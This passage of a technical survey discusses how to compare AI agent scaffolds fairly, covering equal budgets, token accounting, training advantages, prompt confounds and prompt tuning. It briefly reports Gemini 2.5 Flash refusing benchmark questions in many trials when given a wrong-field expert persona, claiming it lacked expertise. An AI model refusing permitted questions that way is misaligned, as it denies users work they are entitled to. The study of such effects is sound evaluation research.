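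### The same budget for extra calls

A scaffold with a planner, a reviewer or several voting agents usually calls the model more often than a simple one, and extra calls tend to help however they are organised. Suppose a simple scaffold passes half its tasks on the first attempt. With three independent attempts and a check that always recognised a correct one, it would pass 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The gain would be smaller in practice, because attempts at the same task aren't independent and checks make mistakes. Even so, a complex scaffold that makes three times as many calls has to beat the simple scaffold with three attempts. Beating a single attempt shows only that the extra computation was useful, and the user could get that benefit by running the simple scaffold more times.

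This criticism goes back at least to *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), in which Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues tested agents on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They found that simple baselines, such as calling the model again when its code failed the example tests, could match much more elaborate agents at lower cost. They argued that agent evaluations should report cost alongside accuracy.

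Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, ran a direct test with equal budgets. They gave four models questions that require combining several facts, from two datasets, FRAMES and MuSiQue. A single agent got the whole budget of thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers. Five multi-agent designs had to divide the same budget. In the sequential design, a planner splits the question into steps, a series of workers handle them in order, and a last agent combines the results. Other designs had agents work on parts in parallel, take roles such as solver and sceptic, debate each other, or answer independently for a judge to choose. Average accuracy over the four models and two datasets was:

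| Thinking-token budget | Single agent | Sequential | Parallel subtasks | Parallel roles | Debate | Independent answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

A budget of 100 tokens is too small for any useful reasoning. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent was clearly ahead on average, but at 10,000 tokens, three of the multi-agent designs scored almost as well. Debate sometimes beat the single agent, for example by 47.0% to 41.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue at 5,000 tokens. The table is therefore better evidence for the claim that multiple agents gave no general advantage than for the claim in the paper's title.

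The token budgets were caps, so the agents could use different amounts. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a cap of 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, the sequential design wrote about twice as much visible reasoning as the single agent. This favoured the sequential design, but it still did worse. The single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the sequential design got wrong, and the reverse happened on 72.

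Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason for the result. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single agent can see, and *M* the messages that agents pass to each other. Since the agents write *M* from *C*, the messages can't contain more information about the answer than *C* does. In symbols, I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*), where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An ideal single agent could write the same messages and then answer as the last agent would, so its lowest possible error rate is no higher than the multi-agent system's.

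This proof assumes ideal readers with no limit on computation, which language models are not. When the researchers replaced 30% of the context's tokens with random ones, the single agent was still ahead, but at 70% the sequential design clearly won, probably because working in steps helped it filter out the random tokens. The proof also doesn't cover a reviewer that runs tests, because the test results are new information that wasn't in *C*. The experiment used no tools, so finding out whether reviewers help enough in coding to justify the tokens they use requires a separate experiment, in which the simple scaffold can also run the tests and has the same budget.

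An equal-budget comparison has to specify which budget is equal. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) gives every scaffold two million tokens per trial, counting both input and output, and the coder and tester in its two-agent scaffold share that total. This is stricter than equalising thinking tokens, because it also counts the tokens agents use to read each other's messages. However, the step limit is 200 per agent, so the two-agent scaffold can take up to 400 steps, twice as many as a single agent.

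### Counting tokens and money

Scaffolds with similar pass rates can have very different costs, though some of the most striking figures need care. Vats and Golev ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 command-line tasks, with one trial per task:

| Scaffold | Pass rate, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Pass rate, MiniMax | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
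|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

Tokens per solved task means all the tokens from all 50 trials, including the failures, divided by the number of tasks solved. By this measure OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens as Goose, while the pass rates were between zero and eight points apart. (The paper's breakdown of failures counts up to two fewer solved tasks per configuration, which would make the largest gap ten points.)

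The 40-fold difference is hard to believe. Goose took about 18 turns per trial with Qwen, so its reported total is only about 750 tokens per turn. An agent that sends its instructions, tool definitions and history with every call should normally use far more. OpenCode's figure is about 26,000 per turn, which is plausible. For OpenCode and OpenHands, Vats and Golev added up new input, output and cached tokens (input the provider has already processed and can reuse), but for Goose they had only the single total it reported. The difference may therefore be largely an artefact of what Goose counts. Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting as one possible cause but maintain that the ratio is robust.

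Other studies find smaller differences. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in all three scaffolds tested. HarnessTax, a study from Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab and the company Arena, tested seven models in Claude Code, Codex and Pi on 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, with three trials per task. Dickson reports that the choice of scaffold changed pass rates by only a few points but multiplied the cost of running the models.

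Arjmandi's study shows how an accounting error can exaggerate a difference in cost. His first version, from August 2026, reported that deepagents cost 2.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's scaffold and 1.8 times as much as OpenAI's. He withdrew both figures in September because his software had counted cached tokens twice for deepagents. Some scaffolds, including deepagents, count cached tokens as part of their input tokens, while others list them separately. For a trial with 1,000 input tokens, of which 950 involved the cache, the software recorded 1,950.

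The corrected cost ratios are 1.3 to 1.6 with Opus 4.8 and 1.2 with GPT-5.5. His estimate was within 4% of the actual spending on the OpenAI account, but more than a quarter of the spending on the Anthropic account had no matching record, because 58 trials ended without reporting their usage. Depending on which scaffold caused the unrecorded spending, the true ratio with Opus 4.8 could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3, so deepagents may have been cheaper.

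Equal token counts don't guarantee equal cost, because providers charge less for cached input. Terminal-Bench's developers found that open models cost far more in Claude Code than in another scaffold, Terminus-2, partly because the route they used served little of the input from cache. A different route could change the price without changing the agent's behavior.

### Training on one scaffold, tuning on the test

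Some models have had practice with one of the scaffolds in a comparison. Developers often train a model on recordings of successful trials, and the model then learns the tool names, message formats and working habits of the scaffold in those recordings. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested what happens when such a model moves. Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B learned from trials in OpenHands. Its pass rates on SWE-bench Verified, and those of the model it was trained from, were:

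| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| After training in OpenHands | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |
| Gain in points | 24.5 | 19.2 | 8.2 | 6.4 |

The trained model scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands, where it was trained. The untrained model also scored 11 points lower, so training in OpenHands doesn't explain the whole drop. The gains in the last row better measure the effect of testing a model in the scaffold it was trained in. Training helped in every scaffold, but almost four times as much in OpenHands as in mini-SWE-agent. Both OpenHands scores come from other groups' reports and the rest from the researchers' own runs, so different test conditions could explain some of the difference.

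Thangarajah and colleagues argue that training is the cause, since untrained models vary less between scaffolds. This is true in percentage points, but the other untrained model they tested fell from 29.0% in OpenHands to 8.0% in mini-SWE-agent, a larger proportional loss than the trained model's. Small models seem to perform poorly in mini-SWE-agent with or without special training.

The largest drop in the study was 44 points, from 52.6% for SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B in OpenHands to 8.4% in OpenCode. OpenCode's parser couldn't read the model's tool-call format, so most trials contained no usable action. This failure is more like OpenClaw's unusable patches than a lack of familiarity with the scaffold, and a small translation layer might fix it.

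The advantage also appears when developers improve a model and a scaffold together. In *CoTrace* (2026), one trained model solved 24.7% of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, with mini-SWE-agent and 35.0% with the scaffold developed alongside it. Trials that ended without a patch fell from 155 to 64. Training on many scaffolds may help a model adapt to unfamiliar ones, and *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports such an improvement. However, one model in Thangarajah and colleagues' study had learned from varied formats, and its score still fell from about 50% in OpenHands and Claude Code to 15.6% in mini-SWE-agent.

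It is less clear that large commercial models do better in their makers' own scaffolds. Ben Sghaier and colleagues note that some are reportedly optimised for particular scaffolds. Yet Arjmandi found no average advantage for Anthropic's or OpenAI's own scaffold, and in *What Does a Harness Buy?* DeepSeek's scaffold did no better with a DeepSeek model than three others did. In the SWE Atlas results, however, OpenAI and Anthropic models did better in their makers' products. A large drop in a model's score after a change of scaffold also doesn't prove that the model was trained with the first one. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash's pass rate was 29.3 percentage points lower in Codex than in mini-SWE-agent. It broke existing tests more often in every scaffold except mini-SWE-agent, which the researchers attribute to the model.

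Tuning a scaffold on the test tasks can also make a comparison unfair. Zheng and colleagues tested Meta-Harness, a method in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a scaffold based on the scaffold's results. They started with the GenericAgent scaffold and used the same 350 tasks for the rewriting and the final test, as the method's original paper did. The score rose by 2.8 to 6.6 points, depending on the model. They warn that this isn't a fair comparison with the other scaffolds, since some of the gain may come from fixes that suit only those tasks.

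A scaffold tuned on one set of tasks should be tested on another, but fresh tasks run out. By the end, *Contain, Conform, Compare* had used 479 of its 579 validated tasks in some experiment, and 68 of the remaining 100 came from a single project. Because its rule requires gains in at least three projects, the paper concluded that the remaining tasks couldn't support another confirmation.

### When full equality is impossible

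Perhaps no comparison will ever meet all these conditions. Arjmandi points out that nobody can impose identical tools on products from different companies. Vats and Golev argue that the limits a scaffold lets its users set are part of its design, so researchers shouldn't try to equalise them. Equalising one resource can also make another unequal, since two scaffolds given the same number of tokens may need very different amounts of time.

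An inequality between scaffolds matters only if it changes the gap between their scores, and researchers can often find out by varying it. If one scaffold had 4 GB of memory and the other 8 GB, they can rerun the first with 8 GB. Anthropic recommends a similar check for setting the limits. It suggests guaranteeing each task a minimum amount of memory, stopping the container at a higher ceiling, and choosing the two levels so that scores at each differ by no more than chance. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a ceiling of three times the recommended resources met that standard.

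Existing records can sometimes partly show whether a resource limit affected the results. All 160 of GPT-5.5's trials in OpenAI's scaffold ran to completion, so the smaller memory in Arjmandi's study didn't crash any of them. It could still have made the agent's own test runs fail during a trial, and checking that would require a rerun.

A check of this kind works only if the change takes effect during the runs. Arjmandi suspected that deepagents was expensive because it kept up to 100,000 bytes of each tool's output, so he cut the limit to 30,000 and reran 12 tasks. Costs didn't clearly change. But his logs saved only the first 2,000 characters of each output, so he couldn't tell whether any output had been long enough for the new limit to matter. With only 12 tasks, the results for GPT-5.5 were also compatible with anything from a 20% saving to a 53% increase in cost. He calls the test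 inconclusive and advises others to log the full length of every output and each time a limit takes effect.

The hardest inequality to check is how much the model was trained on each scaffold. Researchers can retrain an open model on trials from a different scaffold and see whether that scaffold then gains the advantage. They can't do this with Claude or GPT models, and the companies don't publish which scaffolds appeared in training or how often. The best available substitute is to run the same scaffolds with models from several developers. If a scaffold wins only with its own maker's models, training is a plausible reason, though the maker may also have designed the scaffold around those models' strengths.

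## System prompts and role instructions as confounds

A scaffold combines an architecture, meaning its arrangement of agents, tools and loops, with prompts that its developers wrote. Suppose a scaffold with a planner, a coder and a reviewer passes 60% of a set of bug-fixing tasks, while a single agent with the same base model passes 50%. The coder's prompt advises the model to reproduce each bug before editing and to run the existing tests afterwards, while the single agent's prompt only asks it to fix the bug. A single agent could follow the same advice, so some or all of the ten-point gain may come from better instructions rather than from using three agents.

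A multi-agent scaffold's advantage over a single agent can depend heavily on what the single agent is given. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study by Xu and colleagues in which single agents with the same tools and retrieved information often matched or beat multi-agent workflows, at much lower cost.

The confound can also make a good architecture look bad. AgentVerse, a multi-agent scaffold, first asks the model to recruit a team by listing a fixed number of agents in a set format. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse's failures with a small Qwen model. Format errors, rather than wrong answers, accounted for 53% of the failures on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and 57% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Clearer instructions or a parser that accepts more variation might fix many of these failures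 without changing how the agents cooperate.

### How far prompts differ

The system prompt in OpenHands is 16 times as long as the one in SWE-agent, another open-source coding scaffold. Mehtiyev and Assunção counted 5,602 characters in OpenHands's prompt and about 350 in SWE-agent's. SWE-agent's prompt contains instructions to find the relevant code, reproduce the error, edit the source, rerun the reproduction script and think about edge cases. OpenHands's prompt covers similar steps in much more detail and adds sections on efficient commands, code quality and debugging, including advice to consider five to seven possible sources of a problem.

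The attempts they studied came from submissions to the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The 19 agents combined eight scaffolds with 14 language models. Some models appeared in more than one scaffold, and some scaffolds ran several models, so the researchers could hold one fixed and look at the effect of the other. The pass rates for the three Claude models that appeared in several scaffolds were:

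| Base model | SWE-agent | OpenHands | Another scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.0% | |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 66.6% | 70.4% | 76.8% (EPAM-AI) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | | 78.3% | 79.2% (Sonar) |

With Claude 4 Sonnet, the two prompts seemed to change the agent's tactics more than the amount of work it did. The agent wrote more bug-reproduction scripts in SWE-agent and searched the code more in OpenHands. But it took a similar number of checking actions per attempt (18.2 and 20.0), and the median attempt took 56 steps in SWE-agent and 60 in OpenHands. Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that prompts matter less as models get stronger, because the gap between scaffolds shrank from 19.4 points to 3.8 and then to 0.9 over three generations of Claude. They suggest that short prompts may be preferable for strong models.

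The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The first two gaps compare SWE-agent with OpenHands, but the third compares OpenHands with a different scaffold, Sonar. The second gap also leaves out EPAM-AI, which ran Claude 4 Sonnet too, and including it makes the gap for that model 10.2 points. More importantly, SWE-agent and OpenHands have different editing tools, so even the 19.4 points can't be credited to the longer prompt. The researchers acknowledge that tools and prompts may both influence behaviour, yet they describe this gain as a benefit of richer prompts. They took the two prompts from the Claude 4 Sonnet attempts, and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet submissions may have used other versions.

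Mehtiyev and Assunção also measured how often two agents both passed or both failed a task. Agents that shared a model but not a scaffold agreed on 71% of tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 85% to 88% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 93% with Claude Opus 4.5. Agents that shared a scaffold but not a model agreed on 47% to 85% of tasks with SWE-agent and 66% to 88% with OpenHands. They take this as evidence that the model, more than the scaffold, determines which tasks an agent solves.

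Some of this difference is simple arithmetic. With SWE-agent, Claude 3 Opus passed 15.1% of tasks and Claude 4 Sonnet passed 66.6%. Because those rates are 51.5 points apart, the two agents can't agree on more than 48.5% of tasks. The leaderboard included both very weak and very strong models, but no scaffold nearly as weak as the weakest model. A selection with similar models and more varied scaffolds could have given the opposite result. Each agent also had only one trial per task, so we don't know how often a second run would have given the same result.

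Newer results give some support to the idea that scaffolds matter less with strong models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports a range of 20 points across scaffolds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only about four with Claude Opus, although the Opus figure combines two versions of the model. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* ran two recent models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, in three scaffolds each. Only one of the six pairwise comparisons, three per model, showed a significant difference, and it was 1.7 points. DeepSeek also concludes that its model's abilities transfer well across scaffolds, although the scaffold still affected the model's scores.

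Unlike these comparisons, *RubricRefine* (2026) changed only the prompt, using a scaffold that checks the model's planned tool calls against written rules before running them. The researchers removed one group of rules at a time and ran ten trials of each version with two models. Without the rules on how to write a call, GPT-4.1-mini's score fell by 14.6 points and that of the stronger GPT-4o by 5.8. Without the rules on choosing a tool, GPT-4.1-mini lost 15.8 points, while GPT-4o's loss of 1.2 wasn't statistically significant. This is better evidence that weaker models need more explicit instructions, though it comes from only two models, both fairly old.

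### Separating the prompt from the architecture

The usual remedy is to test the prompt separately. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), if the version with a new component also gets a different system prompt, the prompt change should have its own arm, or version, in the experiment. A two-by-two factorial design tests all four combinations of two factors with two settings each. It can measure the effect of each factor and whether one factor changes the effect of the other.

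Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, published an example in which both factors are prompts. The model acts as an email agent that has to block phishing messages, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or other information. The system prompt sets the agent's general attitude, and the user prompt accompanies each email and asks for a decision. Each was either neutral or focused on security. The outcome was recall, the share of phishing emails that the agent blocked. With Gemini 3 Flash, the results were:

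| | Neutral user prompt | Security user prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral system prompt** | 52.8% | 67.4% |
| **Security system prompt** | 98.5% | 85.7% |

To find the effect of the system prompt, compare the two rows. With the neutral user prompt, the security system prompt raised recall by 98.5 − 52.8 = 45.7 points. With the security user prompt, it raised recall by 85.7 − 67.4 = 18.3 points. The average of these two differences is the main effect:

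(45.7 + 18.3) / 2 = 32.0 points

For the user prompt, compare the columns. With the neutral system prompt, the security version added 67.4 − 52.8 = 14.6 points. With the security system prompt, it took away 98.5 − 85.7 = 12.8 points. The main effect is therefore:

(14.6 − 12.8) / 2 = 0.9 points

Taken alone, that 0.9 suggests that the user prompt hardly matters. In fact it had a sizeable effect in both rows, but in opposite directions. The interaction measures this. It is the effect of the system prompt with the security user prompt, minus its effect with the neutral one:

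18.3 − 45.7 = −27.4 points

Starting from the user prompt gives the same answer, since −12.8 − 14.6 = −27.4. Some textbooks define the interaction as half this value, or −13.7, so a published figure needs to be accompanied by its definition.

If the two effects had simply added up, recall with both security prompts would have been 52.8 + 45.7 + 14.6 = 113.1%. Recall can't exceed 100%, so given the other three scores, the interaction had to be −13.1 points or lower. The rest of the interaction comes from a real fall in recall, from 98.5% to 85.7%, when the second security prompt was added. Recall is also an incomplete measure of quality, because an agent that blocks every email has a recall of 100%.

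The same arithmetic applies to the developer with three agents. Suppose the team tests the two missing combinations and gets these invented results:

| | Short prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Single agent** | 50% | 58% |
| **Three agents** | 51% | 60% |

The developer compared the top left cell with the bottom right and found a gain of ten points. In the full table, the average effect is 1.5 points for the architecture (the average of 1 and 2) and 8.5 for the prompt (the average of 8 and 9). The interaction is one point. A team that can run only one more arm should usually choose the single agent with the detailed prompt. In this example, that would reduce the measured advantage of three agents from ten points to two.

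Real prompts sometimes include instructions that depend on the architecture. An instruction to send a plan to the coder has to be added or removed along with the planner. The advice to reproduce a bug first can be given to either architecture, so it is the factor to vary.

The gain from an improved scaffold can also come from parts other than the prompt. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes an experiment in which Lin and colleagues measured parts of an improved scaffold separately. The new tools added 3.3 points, the middleware (software between the model and its tools) 2.2 and the long-term memory 5.6, but the new system prompt on its own lowered the score by 2.3 points. One possible reason is another interaction, in which the prompt's instructions suited the other new parts and were less useful without them.

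### What a role instruction adds

A role instruction can include a label (such as "You are a world-class physicist"), duties (such as checking an answer), and rules for what to pass to other agents. Researchers have tested labels most thoroughly, and labels seem to do little to improve accuracy.

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early test of personas. The researchers gave nine open models 2,410 multiple-choice questions, with no persona and with each of 162 personas, from lawyer and software engineer to mother and friend. None of the personas improved accuracy significantly, and some reduced it. Choosing the best persona separately for each question would have raised accuracy considerably, but luck alone could produce that gain, since at least one of 162 attempts at a question is likely to be right. The researchers' methods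 for predicting the best persona often did no better than picking one at random.

In a newer test with harder questions and more repetition, *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 conditions on six models: a baseline, eight kinds of expert, and three personas with little knowledge (a layperson, a young child and a toddler). Each model answered 198 graduate-level science questions and 300 MMLU-Pro questions, 25 times per condition. On the science questions, no expert persona reliably helped any model, even when the expertise matched the subject. On MMLU-Pro, experts helped only Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose score rose by 8.9 points with the engineering expert. The only significant gain on the science questions came from telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was a young child, which the researchers treat as a quirk. A few odd results are to be expected with so many combinations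 of models and personas.

The baseline system prompt in that study began "You are a very intelligent assistant", so the experiment measured the benefit of an expert label over a flattering general one, rather than over no role at all.

Role labels can also hurt performance. When Basil and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash an expert persona from the wrong field, it refused to answer in an average of 10.6 of the 25 trials per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. A multi-agent scaffold that sends a chemistry question to its "legal expert" could lose points this way, even if it otherwise divides the work sensibly.

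Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that when language models first came out, people assumed personas would really help, "but it matters less today." That may be too general. According to Search Engine Journal, another study found that the models best trained to follow instructions gained most in tone and safety from personas but also lost most in factual accuracy. A persona may therefore raise scores on a benchmark that grades writing and lower them on one that grades facts. Both larger tests also used single questions without tools, whereas an agent that works for 50 steps has more opportunities to act on its role.

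*MARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested reviewer personas in an agent scaffold. In the scaffold, an author agent answers a question, several reviewers assess the answer independently, and a meta-reviewer decides whether the author should revise it. The paper compared a version without personas to one that gave the reviewers personas such as conservative or aggressive. Both versions ran with five models on three benchmarks, using 100 problems and three runs each time. The personas lowered the score in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, raised it in three and left one unchanged. Most changes were under four points, too small to mean much individually, but the score fell with all five models on both graduate-level science questions and school mathematics.

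Wang and colleagues plausibly suggest that aggressive reviewers criticised correct answers and that the meta-reviewer sometimes passed the criticism on. They also think the model's natural randomness already gave the reviewers enough variety. All the reviewers kept their duties in both versions, so the result is evidence against giving reviewers personalities, but not against having reviewers.

Prompts that tell agents how to work together can have larger effects. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used a game in which each agent proposes a number and the sum has to match a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and learn only whether the sum is too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the sum keeps jumping from one side of the target to the other. Riedl gave some groups only the rules, gave others the rules and a persona for each agent,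 and gave the rest the rules, personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Personas made the agents behave differently from one another in stable ways, but these differences complemented each other in pursuit of the target only when the instruction was added. The architecture was the same throughout, so someone comparing two multi-agent scaffolds could mistake the effect of one such instruction for the effect of a better design.

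Rewriting agents' duties has also produced some gains in complete scaffolds. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a catalogue of 14 kinds of failure, including unclear roles and ambiguous specifications, based on more than 1,600 recorded runs in seven multi-agent scaffolds. The researchers who made the catalogue also tried to repair two scaffolds: ChatDev, whose agents play the staff of a software company, and AG2, which organises conversations between agents. One repair rewrote the role prompts, for example to make ChatDev's agents respect its hierarchy and keep to their roles. Another changed the order in which agents passed on their work, which in ChatDev allowed work to return to an earlier stage. ChatDev improved by up to 15.6 percentage points, but the researchers concluded that such simple fixes weren't enough to make the systems reliable.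 Testing the two repairs separately was good practice, because combining them would have left the cause of any gain unclear.

### When tuning the prompts changes the winner

The effect of prompts on a comparison also depends on how good the prompts were to begin with. Bai and Shi (2026), in *MAS-PromptBench*, tuned the prompts of one single-agent and four multi-agent designs on nine benchmarks, all using the same nine-billion-parameter Qwen model with its thinking mode turned off. They mostly used GEPA, an automatic method in which a larger model reads records of earlier attempts, identifies what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. In a multi-agent design, GEPA rewrites one agent's prompt at a time.

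The results ranged from a gain of 24 points on BFCL, a test of tool calls, to a loss of 16 points on MATH. The gain came in a sequential design, where each agent passes its output to the next, and the loss in a design where agents answer independently and then vote.

The 24-point gain depends as much on the starting prompts as on the tuning. Tuning raised the sequential design's score from 60% to 84% in a framework called CrewAI. When Bai and Shi built a sequential design in another framework, LangGraph, it scored 84% before tuning and 80% after. Someone comparing the untuned CrewAI version with a single agent, which scored 84%, might have concluded that sequential designs are a bad idea for tool calls. The BFCL scores are all multiples of four, which suggests that the test had as few as 25 questions, in which case the 24-point gain would amount to six questions.

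The next table shows all five designs in LangGraph, with four agents in each multi-agent design. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles.

| Design | HotpotQA, original prompts | HotpotQA, tuned prompts | Nine benchmarks, original prompts | Nine benchmarks, tuned prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 26% | 39% | 49.9% | 54.1% |
| Independent agents, then a vote | 27% | 26% | 58.3% | 57.8% |
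| Sequential | 29% | 28% | 58.4% | 58.9% |
| Coordinator with workers | 19% | 10% | 56.2% | 57.8% |
| All agents exchange messages | 20% | 32% | 59.0% | 61.3% |

On HotpotQA, the single agent ranked third with the original prompts and first with the tuned ones. Averaged over the nine benchmarks, the multi-agent designs stayed ahead, but the single agent gained most from tuning. The sequential design's lead over the single agent fell from 8.5 points to 4.8. A study that tuned only its new multi-agent scaffold would have exaggerated the lead. The remaining 4.8 points may partly reflect extra model calls, since four agents make more calls than one.

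Tuning didn't always produce better prompts. The method adopted a new set of prompts only if it beat the original on 25 validation questions, but the tuned prompts that passed this check on MATH still scored 16 points lower than the originals on the test. Twenty-five questions are too few to reliably pick the better of two prompts. Tuning also helped larger teams less. On HotpotQA and a coding benchmark, it raised scores by an average of 2.4 points with two agents but lowered them by 2.1 with ten. These results come from one small model, and a larger one might depend less on the wording.

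### Five policies for matching prompts

Giving every scaffold the same prompt is the easiest policy to describe and check. It also prevents researchers from favouring one scaffold through better wording, even unintentionally. It works well when the scaffolds have the same tools and differ only in something the prompt doesn't mention, such as how they shorten old messages.

Using the same prompt for two scaffolds can be unfair when their tools differ. Suppose the prompt tells the agent to edit files with a tool called `str_replace` and, if the edit fails, to read the file again with `file_read`. This is useful advice in a scaffold with both tools, but a scaffold with only a bash shell has neither. The model could edit files through the shell, but it may call the missing tools instead. It may then get an error and waste a step, or the trial may end, as often happened when Fan and colleagues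 took tools away from the smallest model in their study. Using the bash scaffold's prompt for both would leave the model in the first scaffold without advice on its best tools.

A prompt published by Bai and Shi shows how easily such a mismatch can arise. The original prompt for a manager agent on SWE-bench Verified listed tools for reading and searching files and three for delegating work to other agents. The tuned version left out the delegation tools, added two for writing files and running shell commands, and told the manager to rely strictly on the listed tools. Bai and Shi say that tuning didn't change which tools were available. If so, the new prompt listed tools the manager didn't have and omitted the ones it needed for delegating.

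A second policy is to match the content of the prompts and let the wording differ. Researchers list what each prompt tells the model about the goal, the working method, the output format and when to stop. They then give every scaffold the same general advice, adapted to its own tools. For example, one agent is told to save the edit with `str_replace` and another to save it with a shell command, but both are told to reproduce the bug first. Wang and colleagues did something similar in *MARS*. All their methods used the same style of step-by-step prompt for the first answer. Only the prompts for reflection, debate and review differed, because those methods have different structures.

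This is usually the best policy for attributing a result to a feature of the architecture, but it relies on judgement. Two researchers could disagree about whether "check your work" and "run the full test suite" have the same content. Adapting a prompt can also make it less effective if its developers had tuned the wording to the scaffold over many trials. Publishing the full prompts with a list of the changes at least lets readers judge for themselves. The list should also cover the task description, since some scaffolds leave out part of it.

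Keeping each scaffold's original prompt, as DeepSeek did, avoids these problems. Developers know their scaffold better than an outside researcher who quickly rewrites its prompt. But as in any as-shipped comparison, the result supports a claim only about the whole scaffold. The policy can also be unfair to a scaffold whose prompt was written for another model, or to a simple baseline that nobody has tried to improve. A long prompt also adds to the cost of every model call.

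Equal tuning avoids neglected baselines by giving each scaffold the same number of attempts to improve its prompts, on tasks that don't appear in the final test. This suits a best-effort comparison, and the change in the ranking on HotpotQA shows why it can matter. But the same number of attempts doesn't give every scaffold the same chance to improve. A method that rewrites one prompt at a time can use all its attempts on a single agent's prompt, while each prompt in a team of four gets about a quarter of them. Giving the team four times as many attempts would make the tuning per prompt equal, but the team would then get more tuning in total. The tuning method may also suit one architecture better than another, so a low score can mean that the method missed a good prompt.

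The fifth policy is to run each scaffold with several prompts and average the results. Suppose that with three versions of a prompt, scaffold A scores 66%, 57% and 60%, and scaffold B scores 58%, 63% and 62%. Both average 61%. A team that tried only the first version would have reported an eight-point lead for A, and a team that tried only the second would have reported a six-point lead for B. The spread of the scores also shows how much of a published gap the choice of prompt could explain.

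Averaging over three prompts takes three times as many trials as using one, and the result depends on which prompts are included. Small rewordings, such as the word "Imagine" that Zheng, Pei and colleagues added to their persona prompts as a check, test the effect of phrasing but not of better advice. Deliberately poor prompts would penalise a scaffold for instructions that no developer would ship. The average is also less relevant to a user, who needs only one prompt. If A reaches 66% with a prompt that anyone can copy, and does so again on new tasks, its poor results with the other two hardly matter to the user.

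## When a scaffold changes the question the model is asked

Two scaffolds can have well-matched prompts and still give the model different tasks. A benchmark gives each task to the scaffold, which determines what the model sees. A simple loop usually forwards the task word for word. A scaffold that delegates has the model write new instructions for each subagent. According to *MS-Eval* (2026), Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all support delegation. A subagent has its own context window, so it may never see a detail of the task that its instructions leave out.

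Two scaffolds have task equivalence if the model inside each receives the same question. The scaffolds can word the question differently or divide up the work, but the model calls that work out the answer must receive everything that determines which answer is correct, including the subject of the question, any conditions, and any list of permitted answers. Otherwise, a difference between the scaffolds' scores may only mean that the model was answering different questions.

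In an as-shipped comparison, a product that garbles its users' requests should lose points. But some parts of a task exist only in the benchmark. Few people send an agent a question with four lettered answers, so a scaffold that drops the letters could score badly on a test without being any worse for its users.

### A scaffold that dropped the answer options

David Gringras, a medical doctor, was testing whether scaffolds make models less safe when he discovered by accident that one of his scaffolds was changing the questions. He describes this in *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), a LessWrong post from February. His revised results from October 2026 replace many of the post's figures and cover 60,112 scored evaluations.

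He tested six models from six companies on four safety benchmarks. BBQ measures social bias with questions about short passages. When a passage doesn't contain the answer, the right choice is "cannot be determined". TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. A set of sycophancy items tests whether the model agrees with an opinion the user has just expressed. These three are multiple choice. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench, which test whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

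Each model answered the items in direct calls and in three scaffolds. In ReAct, a single agent alternates between reasoning and using simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a critic running the same model reviews the first answer. In the map-reduce scaffold, one call splits the task into sub-questions, separate workers answer them, and a final call combines the results.

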